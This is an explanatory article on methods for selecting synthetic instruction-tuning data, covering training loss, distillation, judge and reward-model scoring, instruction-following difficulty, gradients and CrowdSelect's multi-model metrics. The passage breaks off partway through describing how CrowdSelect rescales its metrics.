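# Selecting synthetic instruction data with several language models: methods, evidence and hidden biases

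## What is synthetic instruction data, and why does its quality matter?

Synthetic instruction data are requests and answers written by a language model and used to train a model to follow instructions. A pretrained model can only predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text, so it may well continue a question with more questions. Instruction tuning corrects this with a second, much shorter round of training on requests paired with suitable answers. People can write these pairs, but this is slow and expensive, so since about 2022 developers have had models write many of them. Much of that output is wrong or repetitive, so developers often keep only part of it. Some methods choose that part using the answers or judgements of several models. Most direct tests of these methods involved training small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and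 the results may not carry over to larger ones.

Each training example is an instruction-response pair, such as "What is the capital of Tanzania?" and "The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma." The model that writes the response is the teacher, and the model that trains on it is the student. The teacher is usually more capable, but the two can be the same model.

### What a student copies

During training the student assigns a probability to each token of the response in turn, given the instruction and the response tokens before it. The loss for one pair is the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

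$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here x is the instruction, y₁ to y_N are the tokens of the response, and θ is the student's parameters. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss across all the pairs. If the student gives "Dodoma" a probability of 0.1 (treating the name as one token), that token adds 2.30 to the loss; at 0.9 it adds only 0.11. The sum leaves out the instruction's tokens, which is the conventional choice according to *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025). But Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found that a small weight on the instruction tokens improved results on multiple-choice and short-answer tests when the training responses were short.

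No term in this formula depends on whether the response is true. If the teacher wrote "Dar es Salaam", training raises the probability of that answer in the same way. The formula also doesn't distinguish tokens that state a fact from tokens that make up a polite opening, a bulleted list or a refusal.

A short derivation makes the point more precise. Distillation in the strict sense trains a student to match the teacher's whole probability distribution π, by minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

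$$D(\pi \,\|\, p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Only the second term depends on the student's parameters, so the first can be dropped. Estimating the second from responses the teacher wrote gives the ordinary training loss. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) makes this argument token by token and treats instruction tuning on a teacher's text as a form of distillation. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) explains that minimising the divergence in this direction forces the student to put probability wherever the teacher does. If a teacher answers "Dar es Salaam" one time in five, the student will therefore tend to give that answer about as often, provided it has enough samples and enough capacity to fit them.

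When developers discard some of the teacher's responses, the student learns to match the distribution of those that remain. Errors that the filter catches become rarer, but the errors and habits it misses stay in the data. A habit that makes a response more likely to pass the filter becomes more common than it was in the teacher's original output.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) measured how closely models trained on ChatGPT's answers copy its style. They fine-tuned open models on up to 150 million tokens of conversations, mostly with ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, Meta's open LLaMA model did the same 13% of the time before fine-tuning and 81% after the most training, compared with 83% for a second sample from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. The fine-tuned models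 also produced less toxic text, because they had learned ChatGPT's way of declining requests.

### Early datasets and filters

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write its own training data. They started from 175 handwritten tasks and prompted the model with eight instructions at a time to produce new ones, then had it write matching inputs and answers. A filter dropped any instruction whose wording overlapped too much with one already in the pool, leaving 52,445 instructions. One author checked a random 200 and found that 92% described a valid task, but only 58% had a correct answer and 54% were sound in every part.

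Fine-tuning GPT-3 on data with this many errors still raised its score on unseen language tasks, measured by overlap with reference answers, from 6.8 to 39.9. An OpenAI model tuned on human-written examples scored 40.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that many of the faulty answers were partly right or at least had the right format. This seems plausible, since GPT-3's main problem before fine-tuning was that it rambled and did not stop when it should have. The errors did hurt performance, though. A model trained on answers rewritten by a stronger model did 10% better in human ratings.

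In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) used the method for low-cost distillation. They trained a LLaMA model of 7 billion parameters on 52,000 instruction-response pairs, which OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote for under $500. In a small, informal blind comparison by the five student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times. Taori and colleagues noted that Alpaca gave short answers, as text-davinci-003 did, and that it often stated falsehoods, including that the capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam.

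In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (May 2023) proposed that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which format to use with users. They called this the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis". They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 curated examples, mostly from community websites and the researchers' own writing. Human raters preferred its answers to those of a same-sized model trained on all of Alpaca's data, and found them as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples showed a full or partial refusal, yet the tuned model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts.

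Gudibande and colleagues interpreted similar facts more pessimistically. Crowd workers rated about 70% of their student models' answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, training on the broad mix of conversations lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 17 to 10. Training on 6,000 synthetic questions of the same kind as the test raised it to 22, compared with 31 for ChatGPT. Using a larger base model helped more than adding imitation data.

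If 1,000 good examples could do so much, it made sense to look for good ones in existing data. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) did this with a judge, a language model prompted to score or compare responses. It used ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of every Alpaca response from 0 to 5, and kept the 9,229 pairs out of 52,002 that scored at least 4.5. With GPT-4 as judge, students trained on this subset beat students trained on all the data. They also beat a random baseline, a student trained on the same number of examples drawn at random. Three human raters compared the 13-billion-parameter students on 160 prompts, giving the filtered-data student 63 wins, 64 ties and 33 losses against the full-data one. On MMLU, however, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter student did best with the full set, scoring 40.9, compared with 38.8 with filtered data and 36.9 with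 random data.

All of these experiments used models that are now several generations old, and later work has qualified their conclusions. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that training on 1,000 examples of one task, such as school mathematics, gave far better results on that task than training on LIMA's 1,000 examples. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also concludes that reasoning ability may be less superficial than the earlier findings implied. Filtering has become routine, but bad data remain a problem. *QAQ* (2026) reports that synthetic programming data still contain hallucinations that are hard to detect with current metrics, though training on a selected 25% of the data matched training on the full set in its experiments.

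### How the tests score a model

MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, the two tests that recur most in this literature, both depend on a judge. IFEval does not.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up. For example, a model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. A judge, originally GPT-4, scores each of the 160 answers out of 10, and the model's score is the average. When GPT-4 instead compared pairs of answers to these questions, it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, excluding ties, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time.

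*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts from real users. The judge compares the model's answer with that of a fixed baseline model and rates its preference on a five-point scale. It compares each pair twice, swapping the order, because judges tend to favour one position. A statistical model then turns the 1,000 verdicts into a win rate against the baseline. Among 20 leading models of early 2024, Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of pairs with confidence, while MT-Bench separated only 22.6%. A difference of a tenth of a point between two similar students on MT-Bench may therefore be noise.

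IFEval, introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), is a narrower test. Its 541 prompts contain 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as "write 450 to 500 words" or a ban on commas. The score is either the share of individual instructions the model follows or, more strictly, the share of prompts in which it follows all of them. A "loose" version ignores small deviations such as a stray opening line. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses IFEval alongside IFBench, a newer and harder successor with 58 types of instruction. Such tests don't rely on a judge that could be misled, but a nonsensical 470-word answer would still pass the length check.

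The choice of test can decide which data look good. Zheng and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 3,000 selected conversations, and its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while its MMLU score rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Training on the full set of conversations, which has about 77 times as many tokens, gave nearly the same MT-Bench score (6.00) but raised MMLU to 47.1. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* reports that, on school mathematics, GPT-4o as judge preferred the model trained on LIMA's data to the one trained on mathematics, even though the LIMA-trained model got a significant number of answers wrong.

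Reward models are closely related to judges. Developers train a reward model on preference data, which record which of two responses somebody preferred, so that it can score the quality of any response with a single number. *JudgeBench* (2024) notes that a reward model scores each response on its own, whereas a pairwise judge compares two at once. Developers use both kinds of model in data selection and in testing, so a selection method and its test can easily favor the same kinds of responses.

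### Three meanings of quality

Papers on selection use the word "quality" for at least three different properties. *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (2023) similarly studies complexity, quality and diversity as separate properties.

A correct response answers its instruction accurately and in full. This is what ChatGPT rated for AlpaGasus. The pair about Dodoma passes easily.

An instruction is useful if the student can learn something from its answer. The Dodoma pair is less useful, since a modern student very likely knows the answer already. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, define quality by this usefulness in training. They sorted two large, established instruction datasets by four simple measures, trained models of 8 and 9 billion parameters on the low, middle and high thirds, and found that the length of the response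 relative to its prompt was the most reliable predictor of quality. A single-letter answer to a multiple-choice question can be correct and still give the student almost nothing to train on. The study used one random seed and short training runs, and the benefit was much clearer in held-out loss than in judges' scores.

A good set covers the range of things users will ask for, which no single pair can do. Ten thousand correct pairs about capital cities would make a poor training set. AlpaGasus had a milder form of this problem. Its filter removed 88% of the programming examples, compared with 82% of the data overall, and Chen and colleagues blamed this for the student's weaker coding. In LIMA's smaller experiments, with 7-billion-parameter students, varied questions from Stack Exchange gave better results than the same number of uniform how-to articles, even though the responses in both sets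 were excellent. Stack Exchange data without the quality filter scored half a point lower on a six-point scale, so correctness and variety both mattered.

### Choosing k pairs from a pool

Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, write the selection problem as a formula. Given a pool D of pairs and a budget of k, find the subset Q that gives the best student:

$$Q^{*} = \underset{Q \subseteq D,\ |Q| = k}{\arg\min}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta_Q; D_{\text{test}})$$

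θ_Q stands for the student's parameters after training on Q, and D_test is a set of examples kept out of training. "Best" here means the lowest loss on that set, which need not agree with what a judge or a user would prefer. During the training of LIMA, for instance, the loss on held-out data did not track the quality of the answers, and the researchers picked the final version by hand.

Trying every subset is impossible because the number of ways to choose 9,229 pairs from Alpaca's 52,002 has more than 10,000 digits, and each choice would need its own training run. Practical methods instead compute a quality signal, a number for each pair, and keep the pairs that score highest or pass a threshold. This treats each pair's value as independent of the other pairs, so many methods add a separate rule for variety. Han and Huang, for example, skip any candidate too similar to one they have already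 taken. The signal can come from one model or many. *CrowdSelect* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) bases its signal on the responses of several models and a reward model's scores for them.

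## What can a single model tell us about a training example?

Most quality signals come from one model. The model may rate a pair, label its instruction, or assign the response a probability that the developer uses to measure difficulty. The signals differ most in whether they depend on the student, the model that will be trained. *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates external scores, such as a judge's rating, from signals computed inside the student. ChatGPT gives the pair about Dodoma the same rating whether or not the student already knows the capital of Tanzania. A signal computed from the student can reflect that difference, but it cannot independently confirm that Dodoma is the right answer.

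### Ratings and rewards

In the simplest case, a judge model rates each response, as ChatGPT did when Chen and colleagues used it for AlpaGasus. The rating measures how good the response looks to the judge, so it misses errors the judge can't recognise and partly reflects the judge's preferences in length and style. It also loses information about the judge's confidence, since the judge returns a 4 whether it is almost certain of that score or barely prefers it to a 3.

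Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SelectIT*, recover some of that information from the probabilities behind the rating. They ask a model to rate a pair from 1 to K, with K = 5, and take the most probable rating as the base score. They then multiply it by the average gap between that rating's probability and the others:

$$S_{\text{token}} = S_{\text{base}} \times \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - P_{S_{\text{base}}}\right|$$

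If the model gives a rating of 4 a probability of 0.6 and each other rating 0.1, the gap is 0.5 and the score is 4 × 0.5 = 2.0. A rating of 5 with a probability of 0.3, against 0.175 for each alternative, scores only 0.63. Oddly, a rating of 2 with a probability of 0.9, against 0.025 for each alternative, scores 1.75, so a pair confidently rated as poor can outrank one tentatively rated as excellent.

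SelectIT repeats this with five wordings of the rating prompt and lowers the average when the ratings differ between wordings. It then combines the scores of three LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, weighted by size. The three models form a small panel, but they all belong to one family and the largest has 78% of the weight. Liu and colleagues used SelectIT to pick the top 20% of Alpaca-GPT4, a set of 52,000 pairs with GPT-4 as the teacher. The 7-billion-parameter student trained on this subset averaged 36.2 over six tests, compared with 34.1 for the full set and 34.8 for AlpaGasus's filter. In later experiments with newer students, SelectIT scored below a random baseline in all six settings.

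A reward model scores an example without writing out a rating, so running it over a large pool takes little compute. DEITA, the selection method from *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, trains two such scorers on labels from ChatGPT, one for the complexity of the instruction and one for the quality of the response. A scorer trained this way can inherit the labeller's mistakes. In *T-SHIRT*, Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5% subsets of Alpaca-GPT4, each chosen by a different method. The model scored 45.9 on school mathematics when trained on DEITA's selection and 51.3 when trained on the examples with the longest responses. Fu et al. suspect that the scorers are biased, which seems reasonable because a second method built on ratings from an OpenAI model did even worse than DEITA.

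### Instruction-following difficulty

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, wanted a signal that needed no outside judge. The obvious candidate is the student's loss on the response, since a high loss means that the response contains something the student wouldn't have written. But some text is hard to predict whatever comes before it. They therefore divided the loss with the instruction by the loss without it, and called the ratio instruction-following difficulty (IFD):

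$$\text{IFD}_\theta(x, y) = \frac{L_\theta(y \mid x)}{L_\theta(y)}$$

Here L is the loss averaged over the response's tokens. A low value means that the instruction makes the response much easier to predict. A value of 1 means that it makes no difference, and above 1 the instruction gets in the way. Four pairs with invented losses show the range:

| Pair | Loss without instruction | Loss with instruction | IFD |
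|---|---|---|---|
| "Rewrite this sentence", with the rewritten sentence | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| "Write a story about a lighthouse", with a good story | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.90 |
| "What is the capital of Tanzania?", with a pancake recipe | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| The same question, with a different recipe | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.05 |

IFD doesn't distinguish the story from the first recipe, although their values are high for different reasons. The story's value is high because thousands of different stories would suit the instruction, so knowing the instruction narrows down the wording only slightly. A student may learn a good deal from such a pair. The recipe's value is high because the recipe has nothing to do with the question. The question still lowers the loss a little, perhaps by signalling that an answer in plain English will follow.

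Li, Zhang and colleagues discard pairs above 1 as mismatched. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), which selects training data for a hardware design language, uses the same cut-off and describes it as a natural boundary that needs no tuning. The cut-off removes the second recipe but not the first. Since the method then keeps the highest remaining values, any mismatched pair just below the cut-off is among the first selected.

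The method still worked well in the original experiments. Li, Zhang and colleagues first trained LLaMA-7B briefly on 1,000 varied examples, so that it could follow instructions to some degree, and then used it to score all of Alpaca. Three people compared a student trained on the top 5% with one trained on the full set. They preferred the student trained on the top 5% on 49 of 100 prompts and the other on 26. The top 5% contained many requests to write stories and explain concepts, while the bottom 5% mostly asked for edits to sentences. A student trained on the examples with the highest loss, without the division, did much worse than the one trained on the full set. The method's gains were uneven, however. The score on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 42.7 to 53.9, but the score on MMLU fell from 41.7 to 36.5.

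Later papers often use a different formula under the same name. They divide perplexities, which are the exponentials of the average losses, so the score depends on the difference between the losses instead of their ratio. The boundary stays at 1, but the ranking can change. For example, a response whose loss falls from 1.0 to 0.88 scores 0.88 under the original definition, just below the lighthouse story. Under the perplexity version it scores 0.89, well above the story's 0.74.

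Wang, Li and colleagues argue that no score based on loss alone can separate knowledge the student lacks from intrinsically difficult text or junk. They instead run the student on the reference response and on its own answer to the same prompt, and compare its internal states layer by layer. They assume that differences in the early layers mostly reflect style and format, so their signal is the part of the late-layer difference that the early layers don't predict. In tests of an 8-billion-parameter student on mathematics, code and science, they report an average improvement 35.4% larger than the strongest competing method's. The signal also filtered out deliberately added noise, all of which perplexity had ranked above the clean data.

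### Two refinements of IFD

T-SHIRT starts from the fact that IFD is an average over tokens. Fu and colleagues take the perplexity version and rewrite it as

$$\text{IFD}(x, y) = \exp\left\{-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t\right\}$$

where T is the number of response tokens and Δ_t is the change in the log-probability of token t when the model sees the instruction. Once a response has mentioned a famous scientist and the name "Albert", almost any model will continue with "Einstein", whatever the instruction was, so Δ_t is close to zero. If Δ_t were 0.01 for every token, the pair would score 0.99 and look excellent, though no part of the response depends on the instruction. With GPT-2 as the scoring model, about 22% of response tokens in Alpaca-GPT4 had a Δ_t within 0.01 of zero. T-SHIRT averages only over the tokens with the largest changes, keeping the top 50% or 75% across the dataset.

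Its other change deals with how fragile the scores are. In one pair, which asks for the average of four integers, replacing "average" with "mean" made the score drop sharply. Fu and colleagues create 30 slightly altered copies of each pair, called "neighbours", by adding random noise to the numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. The method uses the neighbours' average score to shortlist twice as many pairs as it needs, then keeps the half whose neighbours' scores vary least.

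With the 5% of Alpaca-GPT4 selected by T-SHIRT, the Llama student averaged 47.7 over eight tests, compared with 46.9 for ordinary IFD and 42.2 for the full dataset. Most of the gain over the full dataset therefore comes from IFD, and T-SHIRT's refinement adds less than a point. On Arena-Hard, the student scored slightly lower with T-SHIRT (6.2 or 6.7, depending on the share of tokens kept) than with IFD (7.2). The whole selection took about 40 minutes on one GPU.

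Han and Huang use IFD to measure something else, which is how much one pair helps a model with others. Their method relies on in-context learning, where a model does a task better after seeing a worked example in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. For each candidate i they assemble a few probes, which are related but varied pairs with complex instructions. The candidate's influence on a probe b is the fall in the probe's IFD when the candidate comes before it in the prompt:

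$$\text{ICI}_{i \to b} = \text{IFD}(y_b \mid x_b) - \text{IFD}(y_b \mid a_i, x_b)$$

Here a_i is the whole candidate pair. The final score averages this over the probes, giving more weight to those least similar to the candidate, so that helping with near-copies of itself adds little to a pair's score. A mismatched pair should score low, because a pancake recipe is a poor demonstration of how to answer questions about Africa.

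Students trained on the 10% of pairs with the best scores beat students trained on the full data in all four combinations of two models and two datasets. They also beat students trained on IFD's selection in three of the four, mostly by small margins. The abstract says that difficulty correlates negatively with influence, but the paper's table gives positive rank correlations of 0.39 and 0.26. The two signals are nearly unrelated at the top of the rankings, where the hardest 10% and the most influential 10% overlapped by 10.1% on Alpaca-GPT4 and 14.4% on the other dataset, compared with 10% expected by chance.

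### Tags, length and coverage

In *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT give each instruction tags that briefly describe what the user wants. After they merged duplicates and dropped rare tags, about 6,600 remained. They measure an instruction's complexity by its number of tags, and a dataset's diversity by the share of all tags that appear in it. Their selection algorithm goes through the instructions from most to least complex, taking each one that adds a tag not yet covered. It then clears the record of covered tags and repeats the process until it has enough instructions.

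The method chose 6,000 examples from a pool of 306,044. They had 16.6 tags each on average, compared with 4.5 in the pool. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA student trained on them scored 6.44 on MT-Bench, and Vicuna, a model of the same size trained on 125,000 conversations, scored 6.39. That difference is too small to mean much, but the student used a twentieth of the data. When Lu and colleagues varied the two properties separately, more tags per instruction generally helped. Wider coverage helped too, though scores changed little between 50% and 90% of the tags. They suggest this may be because ChatGPT misses some tags and some tags matter more than others. A more basic limitation is that the method uses only the instruction, so the question about Tanzania gets the same tags whether the response is Dodoma, Dar es Salaam or something irrelevant.

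Response length can be measured without a model, so it is a useful check on signals that need one. In the T-SHIRT experiments, choosing the longest responses gave the Llama student an average of 46.8, almost level with IFD and above DEITA's 45.6. Necula and colleagues found that the ratio of response length to prompt length predicted usefulness best, and they tested whether it was a proxy for another property. When they removed the pairs with the highest ratios and sorted the rest by how closely the response matched the prompt in meaning, the results for that measure changed noticeably. When they did the reverse, the results for length ratio hardly changed. The ratio isn't the same as length, however. In one of their two datasets, 85.5% of the pairs with the highest ratios were in the group with the shortest total length. They warn that a filter of this kind undervalues short answers that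 are correct and useful, which would include "Dodoma".

Developers usually measure coverage with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, designed so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. Embeddings often come from a language model's internal states. For example, one comparison method in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) takes them from the last layer of Llama-2-7B. A selection method can then group the pool into clusters and draw from each, or skip any pair whose embedding is too close to that of a pair it already has. But two pairs that differ only in naming Dodoma or Dar es Salaam have almost the same embedding, so the embeddings don't indicate which pair to keep.

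Evidence on coverage is mixed. When Li, Zhang and colleagues sampled from clusters of Alpaca without any other signal, the student did about as well as with random data. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) argues that coverage matters more than difficulty, based on experiments with Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B and subsets from 1% to 75% of the data. Its three datasets are made up of multiple-choice questions, where a wrong or badly written response is much less of a problem than in Alpaca, so both findings may be right.

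### Gradients

The signals so far are indirect, in that none measures what training on a pair would do to the student. Gradients come closer. The gradient of the loss on a pair z gives the direction in which the parameters should move to reduce that loss. One small training step on z, with step size η, changes the loss on some other example v by approximately

$$\Delta L(v) \approx -\eta \, \nabla L(v) \cdot \nabla L(z)$$

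If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and training on z reduces the loss on v. According to *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (2025), TracIn sums these products over several points in training, and LESS extends the idea to large language models. LESS compresses the gradients and corrects for the way the training algorithm scales its steps. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that training on just 5% of the data, selected by LESS, can match training on the full set.

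The developer has to supply v, a set of examples of the target task, and the selection is only as broad as that set. *Towards Efficient Threat Intelligence Instruction Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that choosing by influence alone favours the target task and neglects other abilities. With a large model, calculating and storing a gradient for every pair also takes a lot of compute and disk space.

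Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, avoid both requirements. They train GPT-2 on the whole dataset with five separate adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a frozen model. For each pair they record the average size of the gradient after the first and second epochs (passes through the data), G₁ and G₂, and the variance of its size across the adapters after the second, V₂. The score is

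$$u = \frac{G_1 - G_2}{G_1 + \epsilon} \cdot \frac{1}{V_2 + \epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A pair scores well if GPT-2 learns it quickly and the five adapters agree about how much remains to be learned. Yuan and colleagues divide the drop by G₁ so that pairs with large gradients have no automatic advantage. But they leave the variance on its original scale. If every gradient for a pair were half the size, the first factor would stay the same and the second would be four times as large, so the score favours pairs with small gradients.

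Two language models judged students trained on the 5% to 15% of the data that the method selected against students trained on random subsets or on subsets chosen by IFD. The method's students did at least as well in 19 of 24 comparisons. People also compared 13-billion-parameter students trained on 10% of the data with students trained on all of it. The students trained on less data won 44 to 37 on one dataset and 49 to 43 on the other, with the rest tied. Those margins could easily be due to chance, but matching the full data with a tenth of it is still useful. The method ignores the direction of the gradient, so it may undervalue a pair that teaches something rare.

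### Several answers from one model

All the signals based on loss compare the student with a single reference response, yet many instructions have several good answers. In *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) look at how much a model's own answers vary. They sample five answers to each instruction, with a setting that makes the output fairly random, and turn each into an embedding of length 1. If μ is the average of the five, their spread is

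$$D = 1 - \lVert \mu \rVert^2$$

D is 0 for identical answers and 0.8 for five completely unrelated ones. A second number, I, is the share of the variation among answers that lies outside its main direction. It should separate answers that differ in several ways from answers that differ in only one, such as length. The final score is a weighted average of D and I, and the method takes the best instructions from each of 1,000 clusters.

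A Llama 3 student with 8 billion parameters averaged 50.9 on tests of reasoning, knowledge and coding after training on 10,000 pairs selected from Alpaca-GPT4 by answer divergence. The average was 49.4 with pairs selected by IFD computed with GPT-2, and 46.1 with pairs chosen at random. Answer divergence had the best average in all six combinations of model and dataset, but its results depend heavily on its settings. The average fell to about 44 with D or I alone, and to about 46, no better than random choice, with 500 or 2,000 clusters. The settings Li, Wang and colleagues chose were the best on the same tests they used to compare methods, so part of the advantage may come from tuning.

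The second number, I, is zero when the five answers split cleanly into two camps, say three for "yes" and two for "no", because all the variation then lies along one line. Yet this is a clear disagreement about substance, which the method is meant to find. High scores can also come from vague instructions, as Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge. And since the score ignores the response in the dataset, an instruction can rank first even if its response is wrong.

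### Errors that repetition leaves in place

Several of these methods take repeated readings from one model. SelectIT varies the prompt, T-SHIRT adds noise, answer divergence draws five samples, and the gradient method trains five adapters on the same frozen GPT-2. What this can achieve is easy to write down. Suppose reading j of a pair z is

$$s_j(z) = q(z) + b(z) + \varepsilon_j$$

where q is the pair's real value, b is the model's systematic error about it, and ε_j is random noise that changes from one reading to the next. Averaging n independent readings divides the variance of the noise by n. It does nothing to b.

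A model may have learned that the capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam, when it is Dodoma. As a judge, it gives the question paired with the wrong answer a high rating under every wording of the prompt. It also gives the same wrong answer all five times it is asked, so the spread is close to zero, and a method that selects instructions with high spread skips this one even though the student needs the correct answer. The model's loss is high on "Dodoma", but also on every other city except Dar es Salaam, so the loss doesn't identify the correct answer.

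Changing the model used to select data doesn't necessarily change the selection much. When Li, Wang and colleagues selected data with Qwen2.5 and trained Llama 3 on it, the average score was 50.2, compared with 50.9 when they used Llama 3 for both. Perhaps the signal reflects a real property of the instructions. Or perhaps two models trained on much the same text have many of the same gaps, in which case adding a second model would correct only the errors that the two don't share.

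## How are many models' answers used to choose instructions?

CrowdSelect scores an instruction by how well a large group of models answers it. Li, Yang and colleagues begin with 100,000 instructions, each with responses from 19 models, and end with 1,000 instruction-response pairs for training. The 19 models only write the responses, and a single reward model scores them. The paper defines an instruction's quality as "the consensus among N LLMs", but the method uses only the reward scores and never checks whether the models' answers agree.

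### Nineteen scored responses per instruction

The instructions come from Magpie, a method that gives a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn and has it write something a user might ask. This produces varied requests for information, code, advice, stories and mathematics at low cost. But no user needed an answer to these requests, so an instruction can be fluent and still make no sense.

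A public dataset, Magpie-100K-Generator-Zoo, pairs 100,000 of these instructions with 1.9 million responses, one from each of 19 models. The models have between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. Three each come from the Qwen2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 families, five from Qwen2.5 and two from Llama 3. (The paper's main text also mentions GPT-4, but its list of models doesn't include it.) Li, Yang and colleagues didn't have to generate any responses because the dataset already existed. A developer with new instructions would have to generate and score 19 responses to each one, then discard 99% of the instructions.

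The dataset also includes scores from three reward models. The paper's discussion describes several reward models evaluating the responses together, but the experiments seem to use one at a time. In the paper's comparison of the three, the results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B are identical to those it reports elsewhere for the same student model.

Let c_ij be the reward score of model j's response to instruction i, R_i the set of responses to that instruction, and Q the pool of instructions. For any metric M, the method takes the k instructions with the highest values and pairs each with its best-scoring response:

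$$S_k^M = \underset{S \subset Q,\ |S| = k}{\arg\max} \sum_{i \in S} M(c_{i1}, \dots, c_{iN}), \qquad r_i^{*} = \text{Top}(R_i, c_i)$$

The metric therefore judges the instruction, and the choice of response is a separate step.

### Difficulty, separability and stability

CrowdSelect has three metrics. Difficulty is the negative of the mean score over the N models, so it is high when the models do badly:

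$$C_i^{\text{dif}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_{ij}$$

Separability is the variance of the scores, which is high when some models do much better than others:

$$C_i^{\text{sep}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(c_{ij} - \bar{c}_i\right)^2$$

Stability measures whether larger models do better than smaller ones in the same family. For each family f, let a_m be model m's rank by size and b_m its rank by score. Spearman's rank correlation between the two is 1 if the scores rise with size throughout, and −1 if they fall throughout. Stability is the average over the F families:

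$$\rho_{if} = \frac{\sum_m (a_m - \bar{a})(b_m - \bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_m (a_m - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_m (b_m - \bar{b})^2}}, \qquad C_i^{\text{sta}} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F} \rho_{if}$$

A small example shows how differently the metrics can rank the same instructions. Suppose there are two families of three models, and the scores run from the smallest model to the largest:

| Instruction | Family 1 | Family 2 | Difficulty | Separability | Stability |
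|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 7, 8 | 7, 8, 9 | −7.50 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| B | 2, 3, 8 | 9, 2, 8 | −5.33 | 9.22 | 0.25 |
| C | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | −2.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

C has the highest difficulty, since −2 is greater than −5.33 and −7.5. B has the highest separability and A the highest stability. B's stability is 0.25, the average of the correlations for its two model families. Scores rise with model size in the first family, giving a correlation of 1, but the smallest model scores best in the second, where the correlation is −0.5. C's stability is 0 because the correlations for its two families cancel out.

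Li, Yang and colleagues suggest that difficulty suits reasoning tasks such as mathematics, where students need practice on problems that most models get wrong. They recommend separability for knowledge and preference data because it finds instructions that some models handle well and others don't. Their case for stability is vaguer, mostly that it reinforces well-grounded signals. Stability can be understood as a check on the scoring. Larger models in a family are usually better, so if the scores rise with model size, the reward model is probably responding to something real, and if they follow no clear order, they may be mostly noise.

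Both separability and stability have quirks that matter when a method keeps only the top 1% of instructions. Variance squares each deviation, so a single odd response can dominate it. If 18 models score 8 and one scores 0, perhaps because its reply broke off, the variance is 3.2. If nine models score 6 and ten score 8, the split is more informative but the variance is only 1.0.

Swapping two models in the ranking changes stability more when their family is small. The Llama 3 family has two models, so its correlation can only be 1 or −1. Li, Yang and colleagues describe averaging five correlations but list six families. If the average covers all six, swapping the two Llama 3 models lowers stability by 0.33, while swapping two neighbours among the five Qwen2.5 models lowers it by 0.017. The ranks also ignore the size of the gaps between scores, so scores of 7.00, 7.01 and 7.02 count as a perfect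 ordering.

### From three metrics to 1,000 pairs

The three metrics have different units, so CrowdSelect rescales each one before adding them. It subtracts the metric's mean μ over the pool and divides by its standard deviation σ, stretches the result to run from 0 to 1, and then applies a quantile transformation, which spreads the values evenly between 0 and 1:

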